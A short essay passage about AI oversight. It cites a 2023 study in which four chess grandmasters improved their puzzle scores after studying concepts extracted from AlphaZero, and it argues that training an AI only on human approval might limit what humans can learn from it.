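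Overseers can also improve. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes four chess grandmasters who studied ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. Their scores on puzzles, graded against AlphaZero's own choices, rose by between 6 and 42 percentage points, although none ended above 58%. A grandmaster who had learned these ideas could presumably approve moves that would have looked wrong before. But AlphaZero had found the ideas by playing to win, without a grandmaster approving its moves. If its developers had relied on such approval from the start, grandmasters might have had much less to learn from it.
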